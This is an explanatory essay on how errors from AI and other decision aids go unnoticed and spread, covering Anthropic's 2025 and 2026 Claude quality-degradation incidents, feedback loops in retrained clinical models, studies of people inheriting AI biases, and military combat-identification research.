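In August 2025, three overlapping faults began to worsen the answers of Claude, a family of language models made by the AI company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first appeared on 5 August and sent about 0.8 per cent of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to the wrong servers. Software updates on 25 and 26 August introduced the other two. On 29 August, a change in how the company distributed requests among servers unintentionally made the problem worse. The technology news site InfoQ (2025) reports that the first fault affected 16 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August.

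Some users noticed in early August that answers had got worse, and complained. Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback, and began to investigate only when complaints became more frequent and persistent late in the month. Its incident page, *Model output quality* (2025), shows that it had countermeasures in place for all known causes by 12 September and declared the incident over on 17 September.

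The first complaints were not convincing because chance alone could have produced them. If 1,000 people each ask ten questions of a model whose accuracy stays at 90 per cent, about 70 of them will get three or more wrong answers. Any of those 70 could reasonably suspect that the model had become worse.

The faults also affected users very unevenly. According to a summary of *A postmortem of three recent issues*, once a request had gone to the wrong server, the same user's follow-up messages were likely to go there too. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one misdirected message. If 16 per cent of messages were misdirected at random, most people who sent ten would have at least one misdirected. If each user's messages all went to the same server, 16 per cent of users would have all ten misdirected and the rest would have none. Concentrating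 the faults in this way makes the drop in quality more obvious to the people affected, but their reports then conflict with everyone else's.

This may also help explain why the company's tests didn't reveal the problem sooner. Misdirecting 0.8 per cent of requests would have lowered a test score of 90 per cent only to about 89.3 per cent, even if every misdirected request had produced a useless answer. A test that used unaffected servers would have shown no change. When the faults overlapped, they produced different symptoms on different types of hardware, so the growing number of complaints did not point to a single cause.

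Much less is known about the effect on use. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the company's account, the software developer Simon Willison judged that the company's reputation for reliable service had "taken a notable hit". This could have led people to check answers more carefully or switch to another product, but it is unclear how many did either.

#### A similar case in 2026

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in the spring of 2026, to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. According to LeadDev, a publication for software engineers, the company made the first change on 4 March, reducing the default amount of reasoning to give users answers sooner. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning during a session, which made it seem forgetful. On 16 April, a new instruction limited some of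 its messages to 25 words and measurably lowered the quality of its code. Anthropic had fixed all three problems by 20 April.

InfoQ (2026) reports that neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's own use of the product caught any of the three problems. However, The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* explains that internal tests of the first change had shown slightly worse results on most tasks, which the company accepted in return for faster answers. Users soon complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, and the company reversed the change on 7 April. A small average loss can hide a large one on difficult tasks, and people who use a tool mainly for those tasks will notice it first.

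At least one user documented the decline systematically. *Mystery solved* (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo, a senior director at the chip company AMD, published an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions. Few users have that many records or the skill to analyse them.

These episodes show that some people can notice when an aid gets worse without warning or feedback from a researcher, but they don't show how many did. Programmers also have an advantage over many other users because they can often run the code and see whether it works. Only people who suspect a problem complain, so the complaints would not include users who accepted a plausible wrong answer in August 2025.

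## How unnoticed errors add up and spread

The people who complained about Claude had seen something go wrong. When nobody notices that an answer is wrong, it can still be used later. A colleague may read it in a file, an engineer may use it to train the next version of the aid, or the user may repeat the mistake without the aid.

### Trust in an aid whose errors stay hidden

The basic Beta model, which adds each success and failure to a running total, assumes that users always see whether the advice was right. Suppose instead that the aid errs with probability *p*, the user notices an error with probability *d*, and she counts every error she misses as a success. She then sees failures in a share *pd* of cases and apparent successes in the rest, so her trust approaches

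$$T_\infty = \frac{w_s(1-pd)}{w_s(1-pd) + w_f\,pd}$$

With a weight of 1 for successes and 3 for failures, a poor aid can earn more trust than a good one.

| Per 1,000 decisions | Good aid, visible errors | Poor aid, hidden errors |
|---|---|---|
| Errors (*p*) | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Detection rate (*d*) | 80% | 10% |
| Errors she notices | 40 | 20 |
| Errors she misses | 10 | 180 |
| Long-run trust | 0.89 | 0.94 |

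The second aid is wrong four times as often and passes on 18 times as many errors, but the user trusts it more because she notices half as many errors. If a company chose between the two aids by asking users which they trusted more, it would pick the worse one.

This illustration uses invented numbers and assumes that the user accepts every error she misses, never mistakes correct advice for an error, and never learns later how a case turned out. It also keeps *d* constant, although people tend to check less as their trust grows. If the detection rate is instead 1 − *T*, someone with trust of 0.80 notices 20 per cent of errors. With the same weights, trust then rises slowly towards 1 for any aid that is wrong less than a third of the time, because as trust rises, the user notices fewer of the errors that would lower it. Real users probably never stop checking altogether, so their trust would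 level off sooner.

### How long a decline can go unnoticed

A user who sees every outcome needs time to tell that an aid has become worse, and one who checks only some cases needs much longer. Suppose reliability falls from 95 to 85 per cent and the user checks one case in ten. As in the earlier calculations, she knows the two possible levels, initially thinks them equally likely, and always checks correctly. Each checked case raises the odds of a decline by about 7 per cent on average, so she needs about 43 checked cases, or about 430 cases in all, to reach odds of 20 to 1.

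By then she has handled 430 cases. The aid has made about 65 errors, of which she has caught six or seven and missed about 58. At the old reliability, she would have missed about 19. The number she misses depends heavily on how often she checks.

| Share of cases checked | Cases before she reaches 20 to 1 | Errors that pass meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| All | 43 | 0 |
| 50% | 86 | 6 |
| 10% | 430 | 58 |
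| 2% | 2,150 | 316 |

Reaching 20 to 1 doesn't correct the errors already missed. If she checks one case in ten, the 58 errors are among 387 unchecked cases, and she would have to check all 387 to find them.

A hospital can leave this work to software that compares predicted risks with what happens to patients. Treatment complicates the comparison, because when a treated patient stays well, nobody knows whether she would have fallen ill without treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) simulated three levels of trust among doctors. With no trust, their treatment decisions were unrelated to the predictions. With calibrated trust, they treated patients at a rate equal to their predicted risk. With excessive trust, they treated nearly everyone with a predicted risk above 50 per cent and almost nobody below that.

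More trust substantially delayed detection in one scenario, but in another it made little difference and may even have sped detection up. The effect differed because trust changed which patients the monitor could use data from. In the first scenario, more trust left the monitor with more patients whose risks had changed little. In the second, it left more patients with low predicted risks, whose actual risks had changed most, so the decline was easier to see. A hospital therefore can't assume that its monitoring will work equally well at every level of trust, even if the software stays the same.

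### Errors that survive review

Organisations often have several people check important decisions. If three reviewers each independently catch half of the errors that reach them, 12.5 per cent get through. If the first catches half but the second and third catch only a tenth each because they trust the first, 40.5 per cent get through. Out of 1,000 errors, the second and third reviewers would together catch 95 instead of 375.

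Reviewers can miss the same errors even if each works carefully and alone. Suppose half of the errors are obvious and half are subtle, and each of three reviewers catches 90 per cent of the obvious ones and 10 per cent of the subtle ones. Each reviewer still catches half of all errors, but all three miss 36.5 per cent of them, nearly all subtle.

An error that gets through review may also look more credible than it did before. If the aid is wrong in one case in ten, and the second and third reviewers mostly trust the first, about 4.3 per cent of the approved recommendations are wrong. A reader who believes that all three reviewers checked independently would expect about 1.4 per cent, and may therefore skip a worthwhile check.

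Errors can reach people who have never used the aid, and Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) propose in *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift* that habits can too. They write about chatbots and use "drift" to mean a gradual, often unnoticed change in what a user believes, checks or acts on. For example, if one member of a family becomes very sure of political claims after long conversations with a chatbot, the others may start to accept weaker evidence too. This is a framework for research, not an experimental finding, and it doesn't establish how often such habits spread.

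### Accepted errors as training data

Developers often retrain a model on recent cases because patients, diseases and treatments change. Retraining becomes dangerous if the model has influenced the outcomes it learns from. *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model wrongly predicts that a patient will die, the doctors believe it and give only palliative care, and the patient dies. The hospital's data now contain a death that appears to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it.

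The researchers simulated this process with records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. Roughly one in ten of these patients died. Whenever the model wrongly predicted a death and the simulated doctors accepted the prediction, the program changed the patient's label from survived to died. It then updated the model on the altered data and tested the model on a separate set of records with the true outcomes.

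The false-positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death, started at 20 per cent and kept rising over 50 updates when doctors accepted every prediction. The AUC, a common measure of how well a model ranks the patients who die above those who survive, barely changed. A model can keep this ranking while it predicts death for more and more patients, so a hospital that watched only the AUC would miss the rise in false positives.

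#### Why the false-positive rate rises

A simplified calculation shows how the rise can happen. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 patients would survive, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of them. If all 180 die as a result of the prediction, only 720 patients are labelled "survived". The developers want a false-positive rate of 20 per cent, so they set the new threshold to flag 144 of these 720. But the model also still flags patients like the 180, so the true false-positive rate is 144 plus 180 out of 900, or 36 per cent.

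If a share *g* of the false predictions come true in the records and the model's ranking stays the same, the rate *F* changes with each update according to

$$F_{\text{next}} = 0.20 + 0.80\,g\,F$$

| Share of false predictions that become recorded deaths | At the start | After one update | After five updates | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 36% | 74% | 100% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% | 33% | 33% |
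| 10% | 20% | 22% | 22% | 22% |

These figures assume that developers use only the newest data at each update, so they are more pessimistic than they would be if developers also kept old, reliable records. But they show that scepticism can have a large effect. If doctors reject half of the false predictions, the rate settles at one third instead of rising towards 100 per cent. Adam and colleagues also found in simulations that sceptical doctors greatly reduced the growth in false positives.

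How developers update the model also matters. The rate rose fastest when they used only the latest batch of data and slowest when they used all the data, including the original training set. In a comparison over two decades of records, a model updated every year on true outcomes did much better than one left unchanged since 1997. When accepted errors entered the data, the unchanged model did better than the updated one. A hospital therefore cannot avoid the problem by always updating its model or by never updating it.

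#### Correcting some of the errors

A second paper by Adam, Chang and colleagues, *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models* (2022), studied what developers can do about it. One option is a threshold that produces fewer false positives. The threshold with the best initial F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, wrongly flagged 19 per cent of survivors, while a more cautious one flagged 9 per cent. From about the fourth year of updates, the model with the cautious threshold performed better on average.

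Correcting errors worked even better than using a stricter threshold. The researchers compared a model that wrongly flagged 20 per cent of survivors, with half of these errors corrected at random, and a stricter model that wrongly flagged 10 per cent, with no corrections. About the same number of errors entered the data at the first update, but the model with corrections deteriorated considerably less. Random corrections restored some true labels among all kinds of wrongly flagged patients, including those flagged with the most confidence, while the stricter threshold removed only borderline cases.

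Both papers describe simulations that assume a false prediction of death can cause the death. Most experiments in the second paper assume the worst case, in which every false prediction does so. Few real aids affect the outcome that strongly, but many influence the label to a lesser degree. If a radiologist's report serves as the correct answer when engineers retrain an image reader, any wrong reading she accepts from it enters the training data. The usual trial before launch would not reveal this, because the doctors don't see the predictions and so can't act on them.

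Adam and colleagues cite a case from outside the laboratory. In 2020, Malik analysed the Zestimate, the house-price estimate on the American property website Zillow, and found that it amplified pricing errors, particularly by inflating prices after an overestimate. Presumably the estimate guided some buyers and sellers, and the resulting sale price then seemed to confirm it.

#### Correct predictions that look wrong

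Correct advice can also spoil the data, in the opposite direction. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) deals with risk scores that already lead people to intervene. Suppose that 40 of 100 patients with a certain pattern of blood results would deteriorate without treatment. The score flags all 100, doctors treat them, and only 10 deteriorate. A new model trained on these records will estimate the risk for such patients at 10 per cent. If the hospital switches to the new model and doctors stop treating these patients, 40 in every 100 will again deteriorate.

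The original advice was right and the doctors were right to follow it, so no user missed an error. The error begins when developers treat the outcome as if nobody had intervened, and it can spread to other models. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* summarises a simulation study from Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, that considers a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Doctors who act on its predictions prevent some cases of sepsis and therefore some deaths. A later model that predicts deaths will learn from data the sepsis model has changed, even if the later model's developers have never heard of it.

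### Mistakes that outlast the aid

People can also learn a system's errors. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, showed participants images of invented tissue samples made up of dark and light cells. Participants had to use a simple rule to decide whether each sample came from a patient with a fictitious disease. For half of the participants, a sample with more dark cells was positive. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 samples correctly but was wrong every time the sample had 40 per cent dark cells and 60 per cent light cells.

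In the second experiment, 100 people had the AI's help for the first 60 samples and none for the next 25, while 99 people worked alone throughout. In the third, everyone worked on 40 samples with the AI and 40 without it, but the order varied between people. The table gives the share of errors on the type of sample that the AI got wrong.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
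| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
| Experiment 3: alone, then AI | 7% | 37% |

People who had used the AI made several times as many of these errors after it was gone as people who had never used it. Practice without the AI did not protect the last group. They made few errors alone, but their error rate rose to 37 per cent once the AI's labels appeared. Vicente and Matute suggest that people who kept making errors after the AI was gone may have needed time to start looking carefully again, or may have learned the AI's way of classifying samples.

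A further test supports the second explanation. The unaided phase included five samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no correct answer. In the third experiment, people who had already used the AI classified 74 per cent of these in the direction of its bias, compared with 53 per cent among those who had not. Careless looking alone would not obviously push people in one direction. Some participants may have used the AI's labels to judge where the boundary between healthy and diseased tissue lay, which is understandable when a system appears to have medical expertise and nobody says which answers are correct.

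In the second experiment, 58 per cent of AI users reported errors in the AI's advice, and in the third, 80.7 per cent of participants did. People can evidently notice that an aid is sometimes wrong without knowing which answers to reject. In the first two experiments, but not the third, people who followed more of the wrong recommendations also judged the AI to be more accurate (correlations of .56 and .61). The extended Beta model would predict this correlation, since people who miss more errors see fewer failures. But people who trusted the AI more from the start may also have checked its advice less.

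Vicente and Matute (2026) found the lasting effect again in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which included a control group that never used the AI. People who were not warned about possible errors got 35 per cent of the critical samples wrong with the AI and 24 per cent wrong afterwards. The control group's error rates were 4 and 6 per cent respectively.

These averages don't show how much people differed. In the second experiment of 2023, scores after the AI was removed varied so widely that a minority of participants must have made most of the errors. Vicente and Matute also describe an influence "in the long term", but their participants worked alone immediately after using the AI, in a session of perhaps 15 minutes. They were not doctors, and nobody corrected them. The experiments did not test whether the bias would last until the next day or persist after a single correction.

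Something similar may happen in practice. Vicente and Matute cite a case study by Kwong and colleagues in which a group of clinicians unintentionally changed how they made decisions after repeatedly seeing a model's predictions. Kwong and colleagues believe the clinicians had intuitively worked out the model's criteria. This would be useful if the criteria were good.

### From people to a model and back

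If people train a model and then learn from it, a bias could in principle grow with every round. Glickman and Sharot tested one round of such a loop in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024). Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53 per cent of the time. The researchers trained an image-recognition model on these answers, and it answered "more sad" for 65 per cent of new groups.

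The model exaggerated the bias because the human answers were inconsistent. If labels are random except that 53 per cent of them are "sad", a model that copies these proportions will match about 50 per cent of the labels, while one that always answers "sad" will match 53 per cent. A model trained to match as many labels as possible will therefore always answer "sad". Glickman and Sharot saw roughly this when they trained their model on such labels, as it called every group sad. When the labels were accurate apart from the same small bias, the model's bias stayed at 3 points.

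Next, a new group of 50 people judged faces, saw the biased model's answer, and could change their own. They answered "more sad" 49.9 per cent of the time before they used the model. In the final block with the model, they answered "more sad" 61.4 per cent of the time even before seeing its answer, which shows they had learned the bias and were not just copying individual answers.

The researchers also ran the chain with people in place of the model. Those who studied the first group's answers became no more biased than the first group, and their own answers had no clear effect on the people who saw them. Two further versions tested the content of the advice separately from its label.

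| Source of the advice | What participants believed | "More sad" in the last block |
|---|---|---|
| Model | It was an AI | 61.4% |
| Model | It was a person | 55.3% |
| People | They were an AI | 54.6% |

The label mattered as well as the bias, but participants did not, on average, become more biased than their source in any of these versions. The model answered "more sad" 65 per cent of the time, and the people in the middle of the human chain did so 54.8 per cent of the time. The rate rose from 53 to 65 per cent when the researchers trained the model, and the new participants only moved towards the higher figure.

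Glickman and Sharot's term "snowball effect" therefore goes beyond what their experiment with faces showed. To test for this effect, they would have had to train a second model on the last group's answers and see how it affected more people. The bias might keep growing, or it might level off as the answers became more consistent and left the next model less noise to exploit. When people worked alone, the initial bias faded after the first block of trials, which would also slow the growth.

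A second task measured how much people learned from different kinds of error. Participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving right, and again gave their own answer before seeing an algorithm's estimate. One algorithm was always right, one overestimated by about 25 points on average, and one made errors of the same average size in both directions. After working with the biased algorithm, people overestimated by 2.7 points, up from 0.6 at the start. The algorithm that erred in both directions did not bias them. The accurate one reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points.

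People thus learned from good advice in much the same way as from bad advice, but they were less aware of the harmful influence. They reported that the accurate algorithm had affected them more than the biased one, although the researchers measured equally large effects.

Glickman and Sharot also studied Stable Diffusion, a widely used system that makes images from written descriptions. When they asked it for portraits of financial managers, 85 per cent of the images showed White men. After seeing such images, participants more often picked White men as likely financial managers, while people who saw abstract patterns did not. These participants had received no advice, so a system's output can influence people who never ask it for a recommendation.

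### Loss of skill

Users who leave a task to an aid may also become worse at doing it, and so worse at noticing the aid's errors. The best-known recent evidence is a 2025 study by Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*. It followed 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland who performed colonoscopies, which are examinations of the bowel with a camera. The centres had introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and the doctors then used it for some examinations but not others.

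The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 after. The 95 per cent interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

Loss of skill is only one of the remaining explanations. The study had no comparison group of doctors who worked the same months without the AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. Venet Osmani, a researcher in clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that the workload had grown. The total number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors may find fewer growths.

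Doctors using the system found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations, no better than they had done without it a few months earlier, although trials have generally found that such systems help doctors detect more adenomas. Something else, such as the workload or a change in patients, may therefore have lowered detection in examinations both with and without AI. It also seems surprising that doctors who had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies would lose much skill in three months. They may instead have got used to waiting for a mark on the screen, a habit they could drop more quickly than they could regain a lost skill.

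Even a modest loss of skill would matter if it also made people worse at checking an aid. Someone who notices 50 of an aid's 100 errors would miss 60 instead of 50 if her detection rate fell by a fifth. The colonoscopy study did not measure whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes. A long-term study with a proper comparison group would have to test both the loss of skill and its effect on checking.

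### Where errors cancel or come to light

Many missed errors have no further consequences. Whether they compound depends on how many new errors each one causes. If a missed error leads to *m* further missed errors on average, and each of those does the same, the total from one original error is

$$1 + m + m^2 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-m}$$

as long as *m* is below 1. The total is two errors when *m* is 0.5 and ten when it is 0.9. At 1 or above, the errors keep multiplying until something else stops them. Someone who catches half of the new errors halves *m*, so a process that would have grown without limit at 1.5 falls to 0.75 and produces four errors in all. An imperfect check can therefore be enough to stop the spread, provided it takes place before people use the wrong answer again.

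Errors can also cancel when people combine many estimates. If a shop's forecasts of daily sales are typically off by 30 items in either direction at random, the average over 100 days will typically be off by only three. If every forecast is 25 items too high, the average will also be 25 too high. A similar effect probably explains why the erratic algorithm in the dot experiment did not bias people. But random errors cancel only in averages. A hospital that wrongly sends one patient home and wrongly operates on another has made two mistakes, even though its rate of operations is correct.

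Some tasks expose errors without anyone having to look for them. A program with a mistake may crash, and a warehouse that relies on a wrong stock count will eventually have an empty shelf. A lender that wrongly refuses a loan, however, never finds out that the applicant would have repaid it. Even when a task does expose an error, it can be too late to prevent harm. In 1995, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* followed a wrong position for more than a day and discovered the error only when the ship ran aground.

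When retraining a model, developers can try to exclude outcomes that its earlier predictions may have influenced. Colacci (2025), in *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, suggests that this could reduce the contamination. It requires a record of what the aid recommended and what the user did. However, the cases in which doctors acted on a prediction are often those of the sickest patients, so excluding them would leave the model with little data on the people who need it most.

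## Studies of soldiers, cadets and military pilots

Armed forces have studied reliance on decision aids mainly through combat identification, the task of deciding whether a person, vehicle or aircraft is friendly, hostile or neutral. Relying on an aid too much or too little can get people killed. A soldier may fire on a comrade because the aid wrongly marks him as an enemy, or hold fire against an enemy because she ignores a correct warning. Much of this research tested students or members of the public, even when a military laboratory published it, so it matters whether people with military training use aids differently.

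### Spotting a camouflaged soldier

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which students looked for a soldier in about 200 photographs of the terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. Each photograph appeared for three-quarters of a second, and about half contained a soldier, camouflaged to varying degrees. A computer program then gave the answer "present" or "absent", and the students gave their own answer with no time limit. The program was right 60, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the group.

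The students' estimated error rate was 27 per cent when the program was wrong and 13 per cent when it was right. The researchers concluded that people over-relied on the program more than they under-relied on it, however reliable it was. The two figures do not show this, because anyone who gives an aid any weight will make more errors when it is wrong. The same figures would come from people who were right about 85 per cent of the time on their own and gave in to the program in only 14 per cent of disagreements. With a program that is right 90 per cent of the time, such people would be relying on it too little, since they would make errors on about 14 per cent of photographs, compared with 10 per cent if they always accepted its answer.

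In other experiments, students gave their own answer before seeing the program's. After 200 photographs, some of them learned how many errors they and the program had made. The students then had to choose whether to be paid for their own answers or the program's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among those who had learned that the program was far better, 81 per cent chose their own answers. In a similar study that the report cites, 67 per cent of students chose their own after learning that the aid had made half as many errors as they had.

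These results preceded similar findings in the experiments on algorithm aversion by Dietvorst and colleagues, and are more striking in one respect because the students had an explicit count of both sets of errors. But the choice cost them little, since a student with 70 per cent accuracy who turned down an aid with 85 per cent accuracy would lose about 75 cents on average.

Dzindolet and colleagues attribute the contrast between the experiments to the order of events. People may use the advice as a shortcut if they see it first, but not if they have already committed to an answer. This is plausible, but the experiments also measured different things. One recorded how much the program influenced each answer, and the others asked participants to choose once between two complete sets of answers. To isolate the effect of order, the researchers would have needed to use the same measure in each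 experiment.

*The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003) reports three later experiments that used the same kind of photographs but examined trust more directly. Students at first considered the aid trustworthy. Once they had seen it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable, unless the researchers had explained why it might err. The explanation increased trust and reliance whether or not they were warranted. Students therefore seem to have excused the errors without getting better at recognising them. They saw each photograph for less than a second, so they had little opportunity to check whether the explanation applied to it.

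### When a target does not reply

Photographs can be used to test whether people can find a soldier, but troops also have to decide whose side he is on. One device for this uses a laser on the rifle and a transponder on the helmet. The soldier points the laser at someone, and a working transponder sends back a signal that identifies the wearer as a friend. If no signal comes back, the person could be an enemy, a civilian or a friend whose transponder has failed. *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009) summarises a Canadian defence research project on how people use this ambiguous result.

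Wang, Jamieson and Hollands carried out two of the project's experiments. They used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell enemies from friends (sensitivity) from her readiness to fire (response bias). For any given situation, the theory also shows how ready to fire she should be. If the target does not reply, she should fire only if what she sees is at least β times as likely with an enemy as with a friend, where

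$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{friend} \mid \text{no reply})}{P(\text{enemy} \mid \text{no reply})} \times \frac{\text{cost of shooting a friend}}{\text{cost of sparing an enemy}}$$

Suppose a soldier meets 50 enemies and 50 friends, and no enemy ever replies.

| | Good transponders | Poor transponders |
|---|---|---|
| Friends who fail to reply | 10 | 25 |
| Share of silent targets who are enemies | 83% | 67% |
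| β if both errors are equally bad | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| β if shooting a friend is five times as bad | 1.0 | 2.5 |

Without the device, the threshold β would be 1 if both errors were equally bad. A soldier with good transponders whose threshold fell only to 0.5 would be relying on the device too little, and one with poor transponders whose threshold fell to 0.2 would be relying on it too much. This measure is better than counting how often people agree with an aid, because it compares their behaviour with what the aid's reliability justifies.

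In the first experiment, 24 people completed a simulated identification task with and without the aid, whose reliability varied. The half who knew the reliability adjusted their readiness to fire more appropriately than the others, who had difficulty estimating it. Participants in the colour experiments at Dalhousie University, who were not told how reliable the aid was at any given time, also adjusted too little. Users may be able to respond sensibly to a reliability figure when they are given one, even if they cannot work it out from experience.

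People who believed the aid was more reliable tended to trust it more, and people who trusted it more tended to rely on it more. There was no clear correlation between belief and reliance, which Bryant takes as a sign that belief affects reliance through trust. The experiment was too small to establish this. If belief affected reliance only through trust, and each of the two links had a correlation of 0.5, belief and reliance would have a correlation of about 0.25, but with 24 people a correlation has to reach about 0.40 to be statistically significant.

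The second experiment varied how users activated the aid and the form of its feedback, to test whether a simulated aid gives the same results as a real prototype. These details affected trust but generally not reliance. A third experiment compared ways of displaying reliability. A symbol that faded as reliability fell made people better at telling friends from enemies. They relied on the aid more appropriately when a single display combined the reliability with the identification than when the two appeared separately.

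Telling users about an aid's bias can also shift their judgments toward that bias. Hollands described related work on an automatic target detector to the technology magazine Motherboard, in *can soldiers trust guns that tell them where to shoot*. Participants who knew the detector's bias, such as a tendency to report more targets, became more likely to identify targets in line with it. Users who know that a detector reports targets too readily should instead be more sceptical of each report, because it is weaker evidence of a real target. Hollands also reported that people detected targets much better with the detector than without it, whatever its bias.

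#### Expectation and civilians

The Canadian project also tested soldiers, though without a decision aid. In a computer game, 28 reservists patrolled a village and decided whether the people they met were friendly, neutral or hostile. Before some sets of encounters, they read a briefing that warned of a general threat. After these briefings, they reported more hostile contacts but were not significantly better at identifying real enemies. They also mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for hostile people, though Bryant describes this effect as marginal. A briefing can therefore change how soldiers interpret the same scene, and presumably how they interpret a missing transponder reply.

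The mix of people matters even more. Suppose a village contains 5 enemies, 80 civilians without transponders, and 15 friends, of whom 3 have faulty ones. Of the 88 people who fail to reply, only 5 are enemies, or about 6 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the earlier example with good transponders. A soldier who learned in training that silence usually means an enemy would be dangerously wrong in the village, even though the device worked equally well in both places. Soldiers also have to know what kind of setting a stated reliability comes from to use it safely.

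### Knowledge of AI and willingness to take its advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023 preprint; final version 2024) tested whether knowing more about AI helps people use its advice. The study included about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Horowitz and Kahn expected people with no background in AI to avoid its advice, people with a little to accept too much of it, and people with a lot to judge it more accurately. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with limited knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

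Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified partly hidden aircraft in ten rounds with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, they gave an answer, received advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still in testing and training. They chose at random whether the advice was right, so it was right about half the time under either description.

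The researchers combined knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into an index from 0 to 1. They then estimated how often people changed their answers after advice from the AI.

| Measure | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

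The differences are modest, and the evidence for the decline at the highest scores is weak. The statistical model's curve for the combined index peaks at about 0.42, but three-quarters of the answers came from people who scored below about 0.31, so the curve rises for most of the sample. The unadjusted averages peak earlier, at around 0.2. Very few people had expert knowledge, and only 25 answered both knowledge questions fully correctly.

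People at the top of the index might have switched less often because they had become better at rejecting wrong advice, or because they rejected more advice of every kind, so their lower rate of switching also doesn't by itself show less automation bias. A further analysis gives some support to the first explanation. Among people who had done badly in practice, about half of the changes made by those with the least background in AI were improvements, compared with nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is better evidence of good judgment than the lower rate of switching, although it again depends on a small group at the top.

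People who were worse at the task also changed their answers more often after AI advice. Those who got none of the five practice rounds right did so more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent among those who got all five right. The average participant got 2.65 right, hardly better than guessing. Someone who is guessing has little reason to stick with her answer, so changing it doesn't necessarily mean she overestimates AI.

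When the researchers described the algorithm as well tested, people with above-average trust in AI were much more likely to change their answer, but the description made little difference to those with below-average trust. Distrustful users may need some good experience with an aid before test results persuade them to use it.

Horowitz and Kahn justified testing the public partly by saying that nothing suggested military personnel would perform this task differently. A later study found that future officers did perform it differently.

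### West Point cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Year of survey | 2022 | 2025 |
| Women | 57% | 28% |
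| Education in science or engineering | 36% | 59% |
| Correct answers in practice | 52% | 77% |
| Background in AI (0 to 1) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Trust in AI (0 to 1) | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Followed wrong AI advice (adjusted) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The last row covers the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Its figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice score, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95 per cent intervals are 15.0 to 21.3 per cent for the public and 4.4 to 12.1 per cent for the cadets, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The paper also reports unadjusted figures of 9.0 and 3.9 per cent, which are lower because they are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those with correct advice.

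Cadets and the public had almost identical overall trust in AI, yet the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. The groups did differ in some of their opinions about AI. Cadets were more likely than the public to call it exciting and to see beneficial uses for it, but also more likely to consider it dangerous. Members of the public who agreed that AI is more accurate than humans outnumbered those who disagreed by 26.6 percentage points, while among cadets disagreement was more common by 6.9 points.

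#### Why the cadets did better

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military education and training with AI may explain the result, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives a reason to doubt that AI training helped, because background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice once they accounted for the difference between cadets and the public. If the training had protected the cadets, one would expect people in each group who knew more about AI to make fewer of these errors.

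A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at recognising aircraft. In practice they were right 77 per cent of the time, while the public were right about half the time. A person who can see that the wing has the wrong shape has a good reason to reject the advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, but five rounds are too few to measure skill precisely enough to remove its influence. A fairer test would compare cadets with civilians who had practised until they were equally good.

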